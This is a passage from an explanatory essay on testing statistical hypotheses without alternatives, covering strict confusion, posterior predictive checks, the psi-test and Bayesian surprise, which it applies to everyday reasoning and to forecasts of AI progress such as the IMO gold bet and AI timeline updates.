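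They illustrate the difference with 100 measurements that scatter around an unknown centre, which the prior places anywhere between −100,000 and 100,000. The measurements average 5.1, and the largest is 8.1. About 15% of the sets simulated from the fitted model have a larger maximum, so the model seems fine. When the sets are simulated from the prior instead, the centre is usually tens of thousands of units from zero, and nearly every set has a maximum far above 8.1. The prior predictive check therefore rejects a model that, once fitted, would predict the next hundred measurements well.

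Like Yudkowsky, Gelman and his colleagues think it reasonable to reject a model when nothing better is available. They point out that a shopper can refuse a defective product even if it is the only one in the shop. Gelman had met such a case in brain imaging, with a model of radiation counts in 22,464 bins. If the model was right, a standard measure of misfit should almost never have exceeded about 23,000, but it came to about 30,000. He had no competing model, but he knew he had to look for a fault in this one.

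Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe this as "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models". Their example from the history of science is Newtonian physics, which was visibly failing around 1900, before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. In an example from their own work, a model of American voting assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted model showed that it did not, and a revised model showed that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states than in rich ones. Gelman and Shalizi regard practically all models in social science as false, so they check a model to find out where it fails, not to decide whether it is true.

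David Draper, in a comment printed with the 1996 article, doubted that anyone can check a model without a rival in mind, because choosing a measure of misfit already requires some idea of an alternative. The coin that repeats TTHH shows what he means. Someone might check it by counting runs, unbroken stretches of the same result. It has 50, close to the fair coin's average of 50.5. Someone else might look at the longest run, which is only two flips. A fair coin flipped 100 times has no run longer than two less than once in a billion tries. Only a person who suspects that the runs are too regular would think of the second check.

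Another criticism of posterior predictive checks is that they use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Suppose a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior, lands heads on all 100 tosses. The fitted model gives a probability of 101/201, about one half, to another 100 heads, so a check on the number of heads finds nothing odd. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, show that in common situations these p-values cluster around one half almost regardless of the data. They cite a value of 0.409 from a case in which the data conflicted seriously with the model. They propose simulating data from the prior and the model, running the whole check on each simulated set, and reporting how often the p-value is at least as low as the one from the real data.

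Gelman does not accept that anything needs fixing. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (Gelman, 2014), an exchange with the epidemiologist, he argues that the p-value is just the probability that new data would be more extreme than the old. He has no interest in rejecting true models 5% of the time, because he never has a true model. Greenland replies that a check on the prior can expose miscoded data or fraud that the posterior check would hide, and he suggests reporting both. Strict confusion is meant to tell people whether their beliefs were badly wrong before the data arrived. Greenland's argument is stronger for that purpose, because Gelman's check tests whether the beliefs are adequate after the data have corrected them.

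Recent work mostly avoids the double use of data by testing a model on data not used to fit it. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) points out that this can take a lot of computation. It also leaves less data for fitting. One alternative is to leave out each observation in turn and predict it from all the others. In *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, Tesso and Vehtari (2026) prove that the results are not independent, because each observation helps to predict all the rest. Standard tests that ignore this dependence detect problems too rarely, so Tesso and Vehtari supply three tests that allow for it. In *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, Dutta and Moran (2026) extend held-out checks to models that generate new data from hidden variables. In their simulations where the prior for those variables was wrong, the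 model could still generate realistic data if it drew the variables from a distribution estimated after fitting, and their check correctly passed the model when it was used this way.

### Whether low probability is evidence at all

Many Bayesians would object to all of these methods because they think evidence is always comparative. Ben Lynn, in *Hempel's Joke*, likens judging a lone hypothesis to awarding points in a competition with one contestant. On this view, the fact that a hypothesis gave the data a low probability means nothing until we know what probability the other hypotheses gave the same data.

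This is plainly right in some cases. Twenty-one tails in 100 flips are enough, by Bernoulli's standard, to confuse the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 90% of the time. But suppose we know for certain that the coin came from a box that holds only 90% coins and 99% coins. The flips favour the 90% coin by about 5 × 10¹⁷ to 1, and because no other coin is possible, it would be a mistake to abandon that hypothesis for its surprisal. Someone less certain should begin to suspect that the box holds other coins, and people are seldom certain outside textbook problems. Lynn allows for this in the last step of his procedure, where the user checks whether all the models fit poorly and, if they do, invents more. He gives no rule for deciding what counts as a poor fit, and strict confusion and Box's check are attempts at one.

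The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a test that compares H with other hypotheses without requiring a particular rival. *Hypothesis testing without Alternatives* (Schiffels 2017) explains this "psi-test", which measures how much better than H the best hypothesis in some broad class could have predicted the data. For coin flips, the class might contain every possible bias, and the best hypothesis is the bias that matches the observed share of heads. After HHHHHT, that is a 5/6 chance of heads, which beats the fair coin by about 4.3 to 1. The ratio is the same whether the plan was to flip six times or to stop at the first tail, because the psi-test uses only the observed data. After 100 heads, the best rival is the two-headed coin, and the fair coin fails the psi-test, although it would have passed a test based on surprisal.

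Jaynes's own example is a coin that can also land on its edge. In 29 tosses it gives 14 heads, 14 tails and one edge. Ms A, who knows coins, had given the edge a probability of 0.2% and split the rest equally. Mr B, who lives on Mars and has never seen a coin, had given each of the three results one third. The chi-squared test, a common measure of fit, rates Ms A's hypothesis as the worse of the two because it penalizes her so heavily for the one rare event. Strict confusion also goes astray here. Her surprisal is 37.0 bits against an expected 29.5, which would happen about 6% of the time if she were right, while Mr B's uniform hypothesis has exactly its expected surprisal and always will. The psi-test puts them in the sensible order. The best rival beats Ms A by about 7 to 1 and Mr B by about 3,300 to 1. (Schiffels's figures imply ratios half as large, because he miscalculated the best rival's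 likelihood.)

H belongs to the class, so the best rival can never do worse than H, and a small advantage is no cause for concern. A large advantage shows that it is worth searching the class for a better hypothesis. But the user has to choose the class, and a class of coin biases fails to catch the coin that repeats TTHH. Half its flips are heads, so the best bias is 50%, the ratio is 1 to 1, and the fair coin passes. Widening the class to include every conceivable hypothesis does not help either, because it would then include the claim that someone rigged the coin to produce exactly these flips, which always beats the fair coin. Jaynes called this the "sure-thing hypothesis", and Schiffels excludes it by giving it a prior probability of zero.

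## Using the test on everyday confusion and on AI forecasts

Outside statistics, people rarely give a probability to everything that might happen, but they do get the feeling that something doesn't make sense. Yudkowsky and his readers call taking this feeling seriously "noticing confusion". In *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, he describes a time he had the feeling and ignored it.

### A false report about an ambulance

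Someone in an online chatroom asked for medical advice on behalf of a friend. The friend had called an ambulance because of sudden chest pains, but the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left. Now the pains were getting worse. This puzzled Yudkowsky, because he had read that ambulance crews in New York took everyone to hospital, even homeless people who only wanted somewhere warm, since the company could be sued if they didn't. But he also remembered doctors staying calm about symptoms that had alarmed him, so he replied that if the paramedics had left, nothing could be wrong. The friend turned out to have made the story up.

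Some invented numbers show what a calculation would have added. Suppose Yudkowsky's beliefs about ambulances implied that a crew would leave someone with chest pains once in 1,000 calls. The report's surprisal is then 10 bits, while the expected surprisal is 0.01 bits, which is enough for an alarm by Bernoulli's standard. But the alarm applies to all his assumptions, including that the report was true. If one chatroom story in 20 is invented, and one in ten of those contains a detail like this, the story is about five times as likely to be false as true.

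The feeling of confusion has the advantage that nobody has to write down a probability first. Yudkowsky complains that it is too easy to miss, and he would have liked a neon sign reading "Either Your Model Is False Or This Story Is Wrong". A reader's comment on the essay adds that people remember the hunches that came true better than the ones that didn't. The calculation comes with a false-alarm rate, but nobody knows how often the feeling is a false alarm.

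Yudkowsky got rid of the feeling of confusion by making his beliefs vaguer. "Paramedics take everyone to hospital" rules out what the friend described, but "medical staff know what they are doing" is compatible with anything a crew might do. Because the vaguer belief doesn't assign a probability to any outcome, it has no surprisal and can't be strictly confused, but it also doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe a story.

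### Why a run of heads feels surprising

A run of 100 heads would astonish almost anyone, although it does not strictly confuse the fair-coin hypothesis. This is probably because people already faintly suspect that some coins are rigged. *A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) fits this explanation, since it defines surprise as the distance between a person's beliefs before and after seeing the data, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

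Take someone who gives a two-headed coin one chance in a million and otherwise believes the coin is fair. Ten heads shift their beliefs by less than a hundredth of a bit. Twenty heads shift them by about 9 bits, because the two hypotheses are now almost equally probable, and 100 heads shift them by about 20. A patternless sequence shifts them by about a millionth of a bit, although its surprisal under the fair-coin hypothesis is the same 100 bits. (These figures average over the updated beliefs. Baldi averages over the earlier ones, which would make the first tail infinitely surprising, because it rules out the two-headed coin altogether. He says that the choice seldom matters, but here it does.)

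Baldi's example is the "white snow" on an untuned television. Each frame is a random pattern with enormous surprisal, yet the snow is boring to watch. It is surprising when it first appears, because viewers have to revise their beliefs about what is happening. There may have been a storm, or a toddler may have played with the controls. After a few seconds they expect snow, so further frames don't change their beliefs.

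Strict confusion and Baldi's measure therefore detect different failures. A person who has only ever considered one hypothesis has no alternative to shift belief towards, so Baldi's measure is always zero. It would stay at zero even if a coin that was supposed to land heads 90% of the time landed tails half the time, which is the case that strict confusion handles best.

### What to check after an alarm

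It is sensible to check the data first, then the side assumptions, and only then the hypothesis, partly because the data are easier to check. Yudkowsky could have asked the chatroom how well anyone knew this friend, which is much easier than revising one's view of how ambulances work. A hypothesis people rely on has also usually held up against a good deal of earlier evidence, while a new report hasn't been tested yet.

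Side assumptions are what must be true for the hypothesis to make its prediction. In one classroom story, students feel a metal plate standing next to a radiator and find that the near side is cool and the far side warm. They suggest air currents or odd patterns in the metal as the cause, but the teacher had turned the plate round before they came in. The data and the physics were correct, but the students had wrongly assumed that nobody had moved the plate.

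The danger in this order is that someone can rescue any hypothesis by blaming the data or a side assumption. Yudkowsky did something similar when he decided, without checking, that these paramedics must have had a good reason to leave. Someone who suspects that the plate has been turned can ask the teacher. If no such check is possible, or if it comes back negative, the hypothesis itself becomes suspect.

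### The Mathematical Olympiad

AI forecasters do not seem to have adopted the term "strictly confused", and Arbital's entry does not mention AI. But the test applies to any AI forecast with a probability attached, because such a forecast is a hypothesis in the sense the test requires.

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano were arguing about how abruptly AI would advance, and they looked for an event on which their predictions differed. They chose an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano recorded the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of this happening at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

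The following year, a tournament gathered forecasts from 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The table treats all four figures as answers to a yes-or-no question and adds the surprisals, which the sources do not calculate.

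| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Expected surprisal | Actual surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.63 bits | 2.64 bits |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.42 bits | 3.54 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.40 bits | 3.64 bits |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.16 bits | 5.44 bits |

If a forecaster gives an event a probability below one half and it occurs, the chance of at least that much surprisal is that same probability. For Christiano this is 8%, so he was not strictly confused, and neither was Yudkowsky. For the superforecasters it is 2.3%, which is only a weak sign of strict confusion, even though their surprisal was 34 times what they should have expected. It would count as significant at the usual 5% level, but it is more than 20 times Bernoulli's one in a thousand.

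It is weaker still because the Olympiad was one of 38 tournament questions with known answers, and people talk about it because the result was so unexpected. If the 38 questions were independent and each had a 2.3% chance of an upset, the chance of at least one upset would be 59%. Singling out the upset afterwards repeats the mistake of the bystander with the palindromes.

Christiano and Yudkowsky are easier to compare. The likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit, and Christiano had promised him "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano at first wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. He withdrew this after a commenter objected that neither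 of them had put much work into the question. Each man had reached his number in a few hours, and the numbers may not have represented their wider views of AI very well.

Christiano also said beforehand how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. His probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He added that a gold medal would suggest his error bars were too narrow in general. This is close to the lesson of strict confusion, because it concerns his own overconfidence and would hold even if Yudkowsky had made no forecast.

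### Fixing the question in advance

Both men chose their wording before the result, but people later argued about what the bet covered. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, partly because the challenge they were using as a model required the AI to be open source before the contest began. Christiano meant an AI built before the Olympiad. On the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that early in the discussion, before looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he had given an end-of-2025 version less than a 4% chance. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

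The difference between 4% and 8% is one bit of surprisal, the same as the gap between him and Yudkowsky. Anyone who could choose between the two versions afterwards could therefore have doubled or halved the likelihood ratio.

Christiano had also given 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as usually the sixth, but the third in certain cases. A commenter pointed out that a problem can be hard for people and easy for machines. For example, software with the right tool could prove the third problem of 2005 in one line. Christiano agreed that this might well be a flaw, but he kept to a mechanical rule because the alternative was to pick the hardest problem after seeing the paper, when the choice could be adjusted to suit the outcome.

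### Pooling several misses

A single unlikely event proves little. Several together can prove much more, depending on whether they are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 10% chance each, and all ten happen. If the events are independent, the forecaster gave this outcome a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and something is badly wrong. But if one cause would bring about all ten, the probability could be as high as 10%, the same as for any one of them.

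Even a partial connection between the events can make it much more likely that they all happen. Suppose the forecaster believes there is a 5% chance that AI progress will be fast. If it is, each event has an 80% chance, and if not, about 6%. Each event still has about a 10% chance overall, but the probability of all ten is now about 0.5%, some 50 million times higher than if they were independent. Ten separate percentages are therefore not a complete hypothesis. To tell whether the results confuse the forecaster, we need to know what probability the forecaster gave to the combination.

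The tournament's AI questions show the problem with real numbers. Besides the Olympiad, participants forecast scores on three benchmarks (standard tests): MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and the experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the Olympiad is included and all four outcomes are treated as independent, the probability of the whole set is about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, well past Bernoulli's threshold, and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which doesn't reach it. If the four outcomes had a single cause, the probability of the whole set could be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and neither group would be strictly confused.

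Some common cause seems likely. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that he, superforecasters, experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. In the tournament, both groups expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Some forecasters also overestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%.

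Four misses with a common cause are less damning than four unrelated errors, but they are more useful because one correction could address them all. If the superforecasters made one error about the pace of AI, it probably affects their forecasts for 2030 as well. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks to humanity, so the people who did best on short-term questions should not necessarily be trusted about the distant future.

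### A trend with a published range

Forecasts that come with a range are easier to test, because the range shows how far results should scatter. Epoch AI, a research institute, merges the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that had set records since September 2024. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) The line rises 14 points a year, and Epoch AI drew a band around it that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten.

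For a record-setting model released on 31 December 2026, the line gives a score of 169.9, and the band runs from 166.2 to 176.3. About one such model in 20 should score above the upper limit, so a single score above it would be only a little more surprising than the Olympiad was to Christiano and wouldn't refute the trend. A stall is harder to detect, because the band covers only models that set a record. In Epoch's data, the AI company Anthropic set the last record in June with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. By 1 September the line had risen past 165 and no model had beaten 162.5, so there was no new record to compare with the band.

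An earlier trend did fail. Before reasoning models, the record had been rising by only 6 points a year. The first reasoning model to set a record, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024, still inside the band around the older trend line, which ended at 137.7. The record didn't leave the band until December, when o1 scored 142.7, above the upper limit of 139.2. Epoch calculated this band in hindsight, so nobody could have used it at the time. Still, the case shows that a trend can break even when the first new result falls inside the band.

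Epoch AI's April 2026 report used four measures of capability to look for a break in the trend, and Epoch now fits the two kinds of AI model separately. Fitting a single steeper line through all the AI models would have changed only a parameter, a number inside the statistical model. No choice of slope can make a straight line bend, so allowing for a break required a different statistical model.

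### Revising a forecast after a surprise

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, faced the same choice in November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. They wrote that the estimate "surprises our model", which is close to saying that the model is strictly confused, although 4% would be too high to meet a strict threshold.

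The data are the first thing to check here too. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall figure was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and the low end would have fit the model much better. The group nevertheless accepted the central estimate and revised its forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who most strongly expected rapid progress, had previously given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now everyone who wrote the update expects it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

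One of their methods kept the model and all its parameter ranges but discarded every simulated future that did not show a speed-up of 1.7 in November. The median arrival date in the remaining futures was February 2027. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, which produces an answer whether or not the model is any good. Box saw the same weakness in the eight successes out of ten. If the model's structure is wrong, the few futures that match the new figure may match it for the wrong reasons. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May, gave slower forecasts, so the answer also depended on which observations the futures had to match.

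Besides filtering, Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed. They considered both new parameter values and changes to its structure, but came to no strong conclusion. Sometimes a forecaster can identify which number was wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes an earlier expectation that AI could handle easy-to-check software tasks about four times as long as those it could handle in METR's standard set. The factor turned out to be around 20. A miss this large also raises the question of why such tasks are so different.

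A model can need replacing even when no observation has been surprising under it. The AI Futures Project had predicted the automation of programming from the length of the tasks that AI could complete. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what length would amount to full automation, and people disagreed so much about the shape of the trend that they could get vastly different dates from it. A method that loose is hard to confuse, like the belief that medical staff know what they are doing. The group added two other measures, the speed-up that AI gives programmers and the revenue of AI companies.

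The forecasts had also been moving in one direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update shortened the group's forecasts slightly, and the November update shortened them a great deal. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the pattern is not cause for alarm. But a model that consistently underestimated progress would also produce it. The methods in the November update put the arrival of AI that can replace the best researchers anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028, which is soon enough for events to start ruling out some of those methods.
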